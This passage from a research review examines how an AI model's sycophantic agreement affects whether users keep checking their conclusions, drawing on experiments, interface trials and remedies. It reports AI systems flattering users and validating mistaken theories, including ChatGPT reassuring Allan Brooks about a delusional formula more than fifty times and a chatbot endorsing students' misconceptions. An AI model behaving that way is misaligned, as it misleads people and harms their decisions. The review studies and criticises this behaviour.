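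The longer emails were no better. Another AI model graded every draft without knowing which persona had given the feedback, and the final scores were practically the same after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts (p = .959). Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and a good writer has little to improve in a complaint about headphones. On a task like this, people who settled for a lightly revised draft did not stop too soon, because the extra work did not measurably improve the emails.

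### What objectivity costs in approval

The participants who discussed policy liked the objective persona least. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.66 on average for respecting their views, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After adjusting for people's starting opinions and the topic, Naveed and Fain found that the objective persona scored 0.7 to 0.8 points below all three others on respect and about half a point lower on satisfaction. It also scored about half a point below the baseline on trust.

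The sycophantic personas, however, were no more popular than the baseline. Extra sycophancy didn't increase enjoyment among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants either. Developers may therefore gain little by making an ordinary assistant more agreeable, but they could lose approval by making it much less agreeable.

It is unclear how much of that loss is due to disagreement. The objective persona was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic personas were instructed to be warm and supportive. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of agreement and tone. An assistant that disagreed in a friendly way might have done better.

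Disliking the assistant could lead people to stop investigating sooner or to continue longer. A driver who finds her assistant disrespectful might close the chat and order the alternator out of irritation, or she might ask the garage instead. Neither could happen in this experiment, because people had to complete every discussion to get paid. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes being contradicted can also switch to an assistant that agrees with them.

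### Effort after a challenge

In October 2026, *Computers in Human Behavior* published Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems. According to a Korean article about the study, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), 438 people each chose a problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

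People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts in more depth and felt that they had learned more. Hall and Hart take the longer replies as a sign of greater cognitive engagement, meaning that people were trying harder to reason through the problem themselves. The default chatbot resembled the validating one on both liking and engagement.

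Longer replies show effort, but they don't show that people would have gone on investigating, because someone who is challenged can write a long defence of a conclusion she has no intention of reconsidering. Lee points out that the experiment covered one conversation on one kind of problem and did not measure whether people made better decisions.

The default chatbot also resembled the validating one. If ordinary assistants already validate people about as much as an assistant instructed to do so, the experiment mainly shows the effect of adding a challenge. In the email experiment, people likewise added about as many words with the baseline persona as with the hard-sycophantic one, and only the objective persona differed. So disagreement seems to make people do more, but there is little sign that more agreement than usual makes them do less.

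### Novices with a mistaken theory

The clearest evidence that agreement does harm comes from an experiment in which people, like the driver, began with ideas about what was wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two small machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each. The students, who knew only the basics of machine learning, wrote down what they thought the problems were before using a chatbot.

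Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with the order and pairing balanced across students. For both chatbots, another model compared the student's messages with the correct solutions and passed any misconceptions it identified to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot went along with these misconceptions, while the less sycophantic one, which had no special instructions, usually corrected them.

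Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not reliably different from no improvement. Students asked a similar number of misconceived questions in both conditions and relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but they relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other.

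Before and after each session, Bo and colleagues also asked the students how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the task was true or false. The less sycophantic chatbot moved students towards the truth on statements they had got wrong, while the sycophantic one produced no reliable change. The chatbots did not differ significantly in their effect on how many statements students judged correctly, ignoring how sure they were.

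Students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program, so the experiment cannot show who would have stopped first. The closest it comes to measuring effort is students' own rating of how mentally engaged they were, which was lower with the sycophantic chatbot. They also reported that it prompted fewer alternative ideas. They had some sense that the work had gone worse, since they also rated the improvement in the program lower, but they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Half noticed no difference between the chatbots, and others blamed their own questions for the poor answers.

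One student's session with the sycophantic chatbot shows why session length can be a misleading measure of how long someone keeps investigating. The student suspected a problem that the program did not have, and the chatbot agreed and supplied code to fix it. The student thought this meant they were on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying to make the irrelevant code run. The student later explained, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

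By then the student had stopped trying to find out what was wrong with the program and was working hard on the wrong repair. The driver would be doing the same if she ordered the alternator and spent the rest of the evening asking her assistant how to fit it. Her conversation log would show a long, active session, even though she had stopped investigating when the assistant agreed.

Being corrected doesn't always make people investigate further either. Another student believed that a program was not overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly replied that it was. The student ignored the suggested fix, kept believing the original theory, and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

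The sycophantic chatbot gave students wrong explanations and useless code along with its agreement, so these results don't isolate the effect of agreement. The result also depends on people revealing what they think. In pilot sessions, Bo and colleagues found that students who asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, got similar help from both chatbots, so the researchers encouraged students in the main experiment to start from their own theories. Several students said that in ordinary life they treated an overly agreeable tone as a warning, and one said that agreement made them "take things with a grain of salt". This may be why some people lost confidence after talking to the hard-sycophantic persona.

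### Conversations that agreement prolongs

The best-known case of agreement prolonging a conversation is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. In May 2025, while talking with ChatGPT, he came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he thought the formula could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days.

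Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and at one point asked "You're not just hyping me up, right". In an article on psychiatry, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues count more than fifty times that the chatbot reassured him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the full transcript through automated classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement".

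Asking the same assistant again feels like checking, but it can make a person far too confident if they count each reply as independent evidence. In the tests that Batista and Griffiths cite, an average model's agreement had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6. Fifty independent pieces of evidence of that strength would multiply a person's odds by about 16 billion, turning odds of a billion to one against his formula into 16 to 1 in favour. But the replies Brooks received all came from one assistant in one long conversation, so fifty of them may have provided little more evidence than one.

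After about three weeks, Brooks asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, about the matter, and Fortune (2025) credits it with helping him break free. An article excerpted by Longreads explains that Gemini received the whole scenario in one opening message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. Under this report's definitions, consulting Gemini counts as verification, but the fifty questions to ChatGPT do not.

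The case shows that agreement and persistence can go together. Brooks's conversation was extraordinarily long, but he spent most of it developing the formula's consequences, and when he questioned the formula, he asked the assistant, which always gave the same answer. A study that measured investigation by the number of messages would count him as exceptionally thorough. His repeated questions also suggest that reassurance did not fully satisfy him, and he may have needed more because its effect wore off each time.

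One case cannot show how an assistant's agreement usually affects people. Journalists and researchers know about Brooks because his conversations went so wrong, and nobody can say how long he would have continued with a neutral assistant. An obsessive interest in the formula could have caused both his long hours and his requests for reassurance.

Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment patterns searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality or lead her to judge or act against her own values. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for this, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them or that they had a grand destiny. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for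 harm. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they couldn't tell how many users later checked with someone else.

Some people act on what a chatbot tells them. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of that group, 18% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not establish whether the AI had agreed with a decision they were already leaning towards, or whether they had asked anyone else first.

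### How strong the case is

None of these studies measured Δ. Naveed and Fain counted exchanges but largely set the number themselves. Hall and Hart measured how much people wrote, Bo and colleagues gave students a fixed time, and Batista and Griffiths fixed the number of rounds. The most direct evidence for the claim still comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that after a sycophantic chat, people felt slightly more strongly that they had talked a problem through enough. In the experiment where clarifying questions shortened people's review of a recommendation, the assistant was asking about their preferences rather than agreeing with their conclusions.

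A small positive Δ would be reasonable to expect, because people often stop when they feel they have enough, and agreement seems to strengthen that feeling. But so far there is better evidence that agreement changes what people work on than that it changes how long they work. Bo and colleagues' students kept working on the wrong repair, and Brooks kept working on the wrong formula. For people like them, the important stopping point came early in the conversation, when they stopped considering that their theory might be false.

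Even if people stop much sooner when the assistant agrees with them, that would not show that agreement does harm. If most people investigate longer than they need to, as Klein and O'Brien's work suggests they may, an assistant that helps them finish could save time with little loss of accuracy. To tell whether stopping sooner did harm, researchers would need to know what another check would have been worth to each person when they stopped.

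### The missing experiment

An experiment could measure all of this with a small version of the driver's problem. Participants would try to work out which of two equally likely causes explains a fault in an imaginary machine. They could gather free clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and tell an assistant their conclusion whenever they liked. They could then submit it, gather another clue or pay 20 cents for a test that always identifies the cause. A wrong answer would cost them $4 of their bonus.

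Because the researchers would know which clues each person had seen, they could calculate the odds her evidence supported. If all her clues agreed and no free ones remained, the paid test would be worth the following:

| Evidence when she states her conclusion | Chance she is wrong | Value of the test | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clues, 9 to 1 | 10% | 40 cents | Pay for the test |
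| Three clues, 27 to 1 | 3.6% | 14 cents | Submit her answer |

Free clues would complicate the first row, because a person at 9 to 1 could get another clue before deciding whether to pay for the test. The researchers could avoid this by limiting everyone to two or three clues, chosen at random, which would leave the paid test as the only further check.

When a person reached a conclusion, the software would randomly show a plain "yes", a neutral sentence, or only the buttons for submitting or testing. The group with no reply is necessary because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as quiet endorsement. Both replies would have the same tone and mention no new facts. A larger version could also vary warmth separately, which Naveed and Fain's personas did not.

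The assistant would have to agree equally often with right and wrong conclusions, so that its agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1 and provided no evidence. The experimenters could explain this to half of the participants beforehand. If only the uninformed participants stopped sooner after the assistant agreed, people would be counting agreement as evidence, and telling them how much evidence it provides should help. If the informed participants also stopped sooner, the more likely explanation would be that reassurance had reduced how much evidence they wanted before stopping. In that case, telling people how often assistants agree with wrong ideas would do little to help.

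The main measure would be whether each person next bought the test, submitted an answer or left the experiment. The problem should stay open until the following day, since a person who closes the window may intend to come back. The researchers could ask only half of the participants how confident they are, because the question itself might make people reconsider.

Suppose a "yes" from the assistant raised the proportion of people who submit without testing by 15 percentage points. Among people at odds of 9 to 1, each additional person who skipped the test would save 20 cents but give up a test worth 40 cents, for an average loss of 20 cents. Among people at 27 to 1, the test would be worth only 14 cents, so each would gain about 6 cents on average by skipping it. The same 15-point increase would therefore be premature closure in the first group and a sensible saving in the second. Researchers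 could also vary the price of the test to find out whether agreement makes people ignore the test's value or only sways those who were nearly indifferent.

Such an experiment would need many more people than most of the experiments described here had. If 30% of people stop after a neutral reply, researchers would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and nearly 1,400 per group for a rise to 35%. Naveed and Fain had an average of 50 people per persona. With groups of that size, a study that recorded one decision from each person could reliably detect only a rise to about 57% or higher.

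A game with a $4 penalty would still differ from three weeks of conversation about a theory someone hopes is true. A company that runs an assistant could test the claim in ordinary conversations. When users state a conclusion, it could remove the opening affirmation from a random share of the assistant's replies, then record whether those users ask for contrary evidence or open a source. The company would not know how much each user valued those checks, or whether they checked in other ways, such as phoning a garage. But it would observe people who had their own reasons to ask and who decided when to stop without an experimenter telling them.

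## Interface changes that reopen a question

If an assistant's agreement does end some searches too early, designers may be able to reopen them without changing how the model replies. They could make three interface changes, each of which should affect the driver's stopping rule differently. Showing her several possible causes before she has a theory gives her other explanations to test the alternator against. Making her pause when she states a theory lets her judge her own evidence before the assistant's opinion influences her. Asking her to review her theory before she orders the part could show her in time that her odds were only 9 to 1.

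Many trials of these interface changes involved doctors or medical students. Most of the trials measured whether participants reached the right answer, and only some recorded whether they investigated further.

### Naming alternatives before a conclusion forms

In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) tested software that lists 16 to 22 possible diagnoses as soon as a family doctor types in the patient's main complaint. Thirty-four doctors in London each saw twelve actors playing patients, six without the software and, on another day, six with it. They diagnosed correctly in 49.5% of consultations without the software and 58.3% with it.

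The doctors may not have investigated more with the software. They ordered an average of 2.8 tests with it and 2.5 without, and their consultations lasted 14.4 minutes instead of 13.7, but neither difference was statistically significant. The data are compatible with an increase of up to 1.2 tests. The doctors always used the software in their second session, so practice could have helped them, although their accuracy did not improve significantly within either session.

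*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) examines why lists of possible diagnoses help doctors. In one of its three experiments, 248 family doctors read a short description of a patient and gave a first diagnosis. They then requested further details one at a time, up to seven, until they were ready to give a final diagnosis. Each doctor did this for one patient without help and for another after seeing a list of 12 possible diagnoses. They requested an average of 4.37 details with the list and 4.16 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

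Certainty had a clearer effect. For each extra point of certainty about the first diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 10, doctors requested about 8% fewer details. The list of possible diagnoses did not make them less certain. It led them to see the details as stronger support for their first diagnosis, although the researchers had written the details to be nearly neutral. Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that doctors felt reassured when they found their own diagnosis on the list. The researchers then tested other doctors with the most likely diagnosis removed from the list, but found no clear and consistent effect on reasoning across the three experiments.

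Timing may explain why these lists did so little. The doctors in Kostopoulou's study saw the list at the start of the consultation, while those in Kourtidis's study saw it after giving a diagnosis. If the driver sees a list of causes after she has settled on the alternator, finding it there may feel like further confirmation.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared a list of named diagnoses with a general request to think of some. Ninety medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. They could order any of 30 tests and stop whenever they were ready. One group had no help. Another wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them before choosing. The third did the same with a list of 17 possible causes, which included the correct diagnosis for half of their patients.

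| | Correct diagnosis | Tests ordered | Minutes per patient | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | 24.1 | 2:59 | 59 |
| Asked to write down alternatives | 53% | 22.0 | 3:28 | 65 |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 23.1 | 3:52 | 73 |
| List without it | 43% | 23.4 | 4:20 | 68 |

Only the list with the correct diagnosis significantly improved accuracy. The general request may have failed because students cannot write down a disease they have not thought of. A list that sometimes omits the correct diagnosis can still help on average. If it includes the correct diagnosis with probability *q*, these results imply an average accuracy of 43% + 32% × *q*, which exceeds the 49% accuracy of students without help when *q* is above about one in five.

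People may not notice when the correct answer is missing from a list. Students whose list lacked the correct diagnosis were more confident than students without help, though no more accurate. None of the groups with help ordered more tests than the group without it, but this is weak evidence about when people stop investigating. Ordering tests carried no penalty, and even the group that ordered the fewest ordered nearly three-quarters of those available.

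### An assistant that asks for missing details

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google built a health assistant that asks people for details they may not think to mention. If the questions are good, the answer takes account of more evidence, so people are more often justified in stopping after they read it.

People first have to notice the questions. When an early version placed them within long answers, only one person in ten answered them directly, and another took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers then kept the questions in the main column and moved the best answer so far into a column beside it.

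In the largest of their studies, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this assistant and with an ordinary Gemini model. They found the assistant that asked questions more helpful but had no clear preference about which to use in future. When they wanted to know the cause of symptoms, their conversations averaged 5.0 turns with that assistant and 3.3 with the ordinary model. The difference in length was not significant on other topics.

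Many of the messages people sent in the longer conversations were replies to the assistant's questions, so the extra length does not show that people were more careful. The study also did not measure whether the answers were right or whether people checked them. An assistant like Google's might give better answers and still make people less likely to notice the mistakes that remain, as clarifying questions did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

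### Committing to an answer before seeing advice

Cognitive forcing is a term from medicine for a step that makes people think as they make a decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient on three-quarters of the questions.

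Some of the 199 participants saw the AI's advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row can be calculated from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
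|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions on which the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing step and 64% without one. But people with a forcing step were no more accurate overall, which suggests the steps also made them reject some good advice.

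On these figures, forcing people to answer first raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate that could be due to chance. If the loss were really 2 points, forcing would improve accuracy even with an AI that was wrong one time in ten. Either way, the case for it gets weaker as assistants improve, unless mistakes are especially serious.

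Forcing does not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The steps failed most clearly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern. Among people who enjoy such thinking, forcing reduced agreement with wrong advice about the ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not much smaller but was not statistically significant.

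Neither result shows whether people investigated further. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, came closer by counting how often people asked for help. They gave 130 participants two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. Two of the three groups could click on ready-made questions to send to ChatGPT, which always answered correctly.

| | Questions to ChatGPT per person | Puzzles solved |
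|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | – | 33% |
| ChatGPT available from the start | 0.63 | 49% |
| ChatGPT available after a first attempt | 1.33 | 67% |

The group that made a first attempt solved only 38% of the puzzles before getting help, so the improvement came afterwards. This is encouraging, because a small change in the order of events doubled how much help people sought. But the group also saw each puzzle twice, which gave them more time and may have made them suspect their first answers were wrong. And ChatGPT made no mistakes; the same step might have spread errors if some of its replies had been wrong.

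Committing to an answer could also make people more attached to it. Wei found that people became more confident at the moment of deciding. If the driver sends her answer to the assistant, the assistant may also repeat it, as the model in Everett and colleagues' trial tended to repeat diagnoses it had already seen. An interface could prevent this repetition by storing her answer and sending the model only her description of the symptoms. If the model then named the alternator too, the match would be stronger evidence because the model had not seen her answer.

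An older trial tested whether people check further when they see suggestions after committing to an answer. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) asked 76 doctors and medical students to record their diagnoses, tests and treatments for sick children described in short written cases. Software called ISABEL then suggested ten diagnoses, and participants could revise their plans. They added an important test in one case in ten and an important diagnosis in one in eight, and this typically took an extra minute.

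For the driver, adding a test would correspond to deciding to visit the garage after all, which is what a reminder should achieve. However, the average number of diagnostic omissions per participant fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. The study had no comparison group that revised its plans without seeing suggestions, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think. The authors' affiliations include the company that sells ISABEL.

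### Considering the opposite

An interface can prompt people to imagine that they are wrong. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on capital punishment evaluate research on it. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more. A further experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave the same result.

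Kourtidis and colleagues cite a review that ranks this technique among the most effective remedies for bias in judgments about health. Leung and Urminsky, however, found that asking web searchers to consider other perspectives did little to change their beliefs, and that broadening the search results worked better. This may be because the people reading about capital punishment already had evidence for both sides, while the searchers had to find it.

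The driver is in the same position as the searchers. Asking her "What if it isn't the alternator?" helps her little if she can't think of another cause. Asking "If a circuit were draining the battery overnight, what would you expect to see?" gives her another cause to consider and suggests a test, such as checking whether the battery loses charge while the car is parked.

Many of Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted recommendations that broke a requirement displayed on the same screen. An interface could also list the user's requirements and ask the user to find where the recommendation meets each one.

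*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts with a similar purpose. The 214 participants judged whether AI-written documents, such as a summary of a news article, were ready to use. Each document came with the plan the AI had followed, and three of the five plans contained a planted mistake. After a first judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

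People prompted to look for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but they were not significantly more accurate than people with no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the prompt appeared to cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half.

The adjusted result may be wrong, because it ranks all four groups in the opposite order from the unadjusted result and makes the tasks with planted mistakes look easier, although people did worse on them. Everyone did all five tasks, so differences between people cannot explain the second reversal. The analysis may have predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

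Twelve other people did some of the tasks while thinking aloud. Both prompts often sent them back to source material they had barely looked at. This suggests that a prompt about a specific part of an answer can make people investigate further, though the study did not directly measure how much they learned from doing so.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Assistants can also tell people when an answer is uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design without a forcing step in which the AI displayed its confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. This design did not perform significantly better than one that gave only an explanation.

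Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than giving percentages. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment on medical questions, people agreed with an AI less often and answered more accurately when it used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. These results concern whether people accept an answer, so they do not show whether doubt made anyone look further.

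An expression of doubt is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an assistant adds "I'm not sure" to 60% of its agreements when the user is wrong and 20% when the user is right. A hesitant "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of one-third. If the driver's odds of being right had reached 27 to 1, a hesitant "yes" would lower them to 9 to 1, and the garage's test would be worth $40 to her again.

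### Reviewing an answer after accepting it

Doctors have several ways to review a diagnosis they have already accepted. In a diagnostic time-out, a doctor pauses before acting on the diagnosis to ask what else could explain the symptoms. The simplest method is to slow down. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, trainee doctors who were told to do this spent more time on their cases but were no more accurate, and other trials also found little benefit.

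Time is a poor measure of careful thought. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that 117 trainee doctors took an average of 115 seconds to reach correct diagnoses and 129 seconds to reach wrong ones. Harder cases may both take longer and cause more mistakes, so this doesn't mean that working faster would have made the doctors more accurate.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a general checklist called SLOW, in which doctors ask themselves whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Kämmer and colleagues cite this trial among studies that have not shown that general checklists substantially reduce errors.

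Deliberate reflection is more detailed. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a procedure in which the doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis and lists the findings for and against it. She also lists any findings she would expect with that diagnosis but doesn't see. She then repeats these steps for alternative diagnoses. Using this method, the driver might notice that her battery warning light has never come on, although a failing alternator usually triggers it.

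Two reviews rank deliberate reflection among the most effective ways to improve diagnosis. But *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested short and long versions of a similar exercise with 186 students, and neither helped. Differences in how much participants knew could explain some of the disagreement, since reflection can only bring out what a person already knows.

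In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who reflected diagnosed skin conditions more accurately, but their confidence hardly changed. Accuracy in these exercises is also weak evidence of whether a doctor would order another test, because deliberate reflection begins after the doctor has read the case.

### What friction costs

Designers use "friction" to mean steps that deliberately make a product slower or harder to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short texts with an ordinary chatbot, with six versions that added friction, and with no AI. One version rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words. Others hid the reply after 15 seconds, gave only one sentence at a time, or replied only with questions.

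All six versions increased people's workload and took them longer than writing without AI. The 20-word minimum raised the time people took from about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot to six and a half. It also caused the most frustration. One person met the minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. They found these workarounds within a single session, so people who faced the requirement every day would probably find more.

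Some friction seemed to direct effort towards the task. People disliked friction least when they had to write their own tentative answer before seeing the chatbot's, and several valued being asked for their own ideas. They remembered about twice as much of what they had written when the chatbot replied only with questions, but someone who already knew their argument and needed supporting information found the questions frustrating. Chen and Gero did not measure accuracy. People sent an average of 6.0 messages when replies were limited to one sentence, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot, but they may just have been getting the same answer in smaller pieces.

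Companies that compete for users have little reason to adopt designs that users dislike, so even designs that work could go unused. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

Making an answer easier to check may be more acceptable than making it harder to reach. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In the driver's case, an interface could show the nearest garage's opening hours and its price for the test beside the button for ordering a new alternator. This would also tell her about the test, which she might not know exists.

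Even a good reminder is not worth showing every time. Suppose a wrong repair costs $400, and the reminder persuades one driver in ten to pay $20 for the test. If the odds are 9 to 1 that the repair is right, the test is worth $40, so each driver who takes it gains $20 on average, or $2 for every reminder shown. At 27 to 1, the test is worth only about $14, and each reminder loses drivers about 60 cents on average. But if a wrong repair would cost $2,000, the test is worth about $71 even at 27 to 1, and the average gain per reminder is about $5. An interface cannot easily detect how strong a person's evidence is, but it can often detect when a mistake would be expensive. Showing reminders only in those cases would also give people less reason to learn to click past them.

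## Changing how the model replies to a stated conclusion

Designers can also change the assistant's reply instead of the interface. When the driver types "so it's the alternator, right?", the assistant could agree, with or without saying how sure it is. It could also suggest a check that would distinguish a bad alternator from a faulty circuit, give the best case against the alternator, or decline to judge. She would learn much more about her car from some of these replies than from others.

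### What each reply is worth to the driver

Suppose the driver has made two confirming checks. Her odds are 9 to 1, so the garage's test is worth $40 and she should pay $20 for it.

| Reply | Odds she should have afterwards |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10 to 1 |
| "Yes, I'm about 90% sure" | 9 to 1 |
| "Charge the battery fully, park the car for two days and see if it goes flat" | 9 to 1 until she tries it, then 27 to 1 or 1.3 to 1 |
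| "Here is the best case against the alternator" | 9 to 1, or 2 to 1 if it raises a fact she had overlooked |
| "I can't tell from here" | 9 to 1 |

If the plain "yes" comes from the agreeable assistant described earlier, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.125. The garage's test is then still worth $36, so she should still go to the garage.

A stated confidence of 90% gives the driver no new evidence if the assistant worked it out from her account, because her own two checks already imply odds of 9 to 1. She would count the same evidence twice if she combined the assistant's odds with her own to get 81 to 1. The figure could still help a driver who felt 99% sure, by showing her that her evidence was weaker than she thought. It would add new evidence if the assistant also knew something she didn't, such as how often alternators fail in her model of car.

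The result of parking the car is evidence about the alternator, but the suggestion to park it is not, since the assistant would give it to every driver with these symptoms. Suppose the battery stays charged 90% of the time when the alternator is at fault, and 30% of the time when a circuit is at fault, because some circuits drain the battery only now and then. If it stays charged, her odds rise to 27 to 1 and she can order the part. If it goes flat, her odds fall to about 1.3 to 1 and the garage's test is worth $175. On average, a driver who orders the alternator immediately wastes $40, while one who parks the car first and pays the garage only if the battery goes flat loses about $15, including the garage's fee.

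An assistant can argue against any conclusion, so the fact that it argues against the alternator has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence by itself. Facts in the argument may still be evidence. Suppose the battery warning light has never come on, which is true of 20% of alternator failures and 90% of circuit faults. If she had overlooked this, the reminder should lower her odds of an alternator failure over a circuit fault from 9:1 to 2:1. An argument with no such fact should not change her odds, however fluent it is.

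"I can't tell from here" changes nothing if the assistant tells everyone the same, though she may still take it as quiet endorsement.

An assistant could give its judgment and also suggest a check, but the order matters if people stop reading once they have an answer. Judges in *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, mark a reply down if someone who read only the opening would leave with the conclusion they favoured, because the facts that limit it appear only later. A reply that opens with "Yes, it's probably the alternator" and mentions the garage only three paragraphs later could be marked down.

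### Hiding the user's opinion from the model

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording the user's message reduces sycophancy more than simply telling the model not to be sycophantic. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into assertions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to both the questions and the assertions. Two AI models then graded the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults.

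Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain. The researchers then tried three remedies on the assertions:

| Remedy | Reduction in sycophancy (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.62 |
| Have the model turn the assertion into a question, then answer it | 0.97 |
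| Have a separate model write the question and pass it on | 1.68 |

Questions score low partly because a reply can't defer to an opinion that the user hasn't expressed. The topics also had no clear right answers, so the experiment does not show that the replies became more accurate. But hiding the user's opinion should make agreement more informative, because the assistant can't echo a view it can't see. If its own judgment is right two times in three, its "yes" raises the odds that the driver is right from 9:1 to 18:1, instead of to 10:1. Rewording may have worked best when a separate model did it because a single model could still read the original assertion.

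"Is it the alternator?" still reveals what she suspects. "What could flatten a year-old battery three times in a month?" does not.

Cheng's group has tried changing the start of the reply instead. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, telling a model to begin with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. The article gives no figures, but the effect is plausible. A language model generates each word based partly on the words before it, and people seldom write "wait a minute" before agreeing. For the same reason, the phrase might also make a model disagree with people who are right.

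### Training, and the word "right?"

Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) announced an early method by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman that penalises a model when a simple detector finds signs of sycophancy inside it. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with a reward designed to reduce sycophancy, according to the model's system card, which describes its safety tests.

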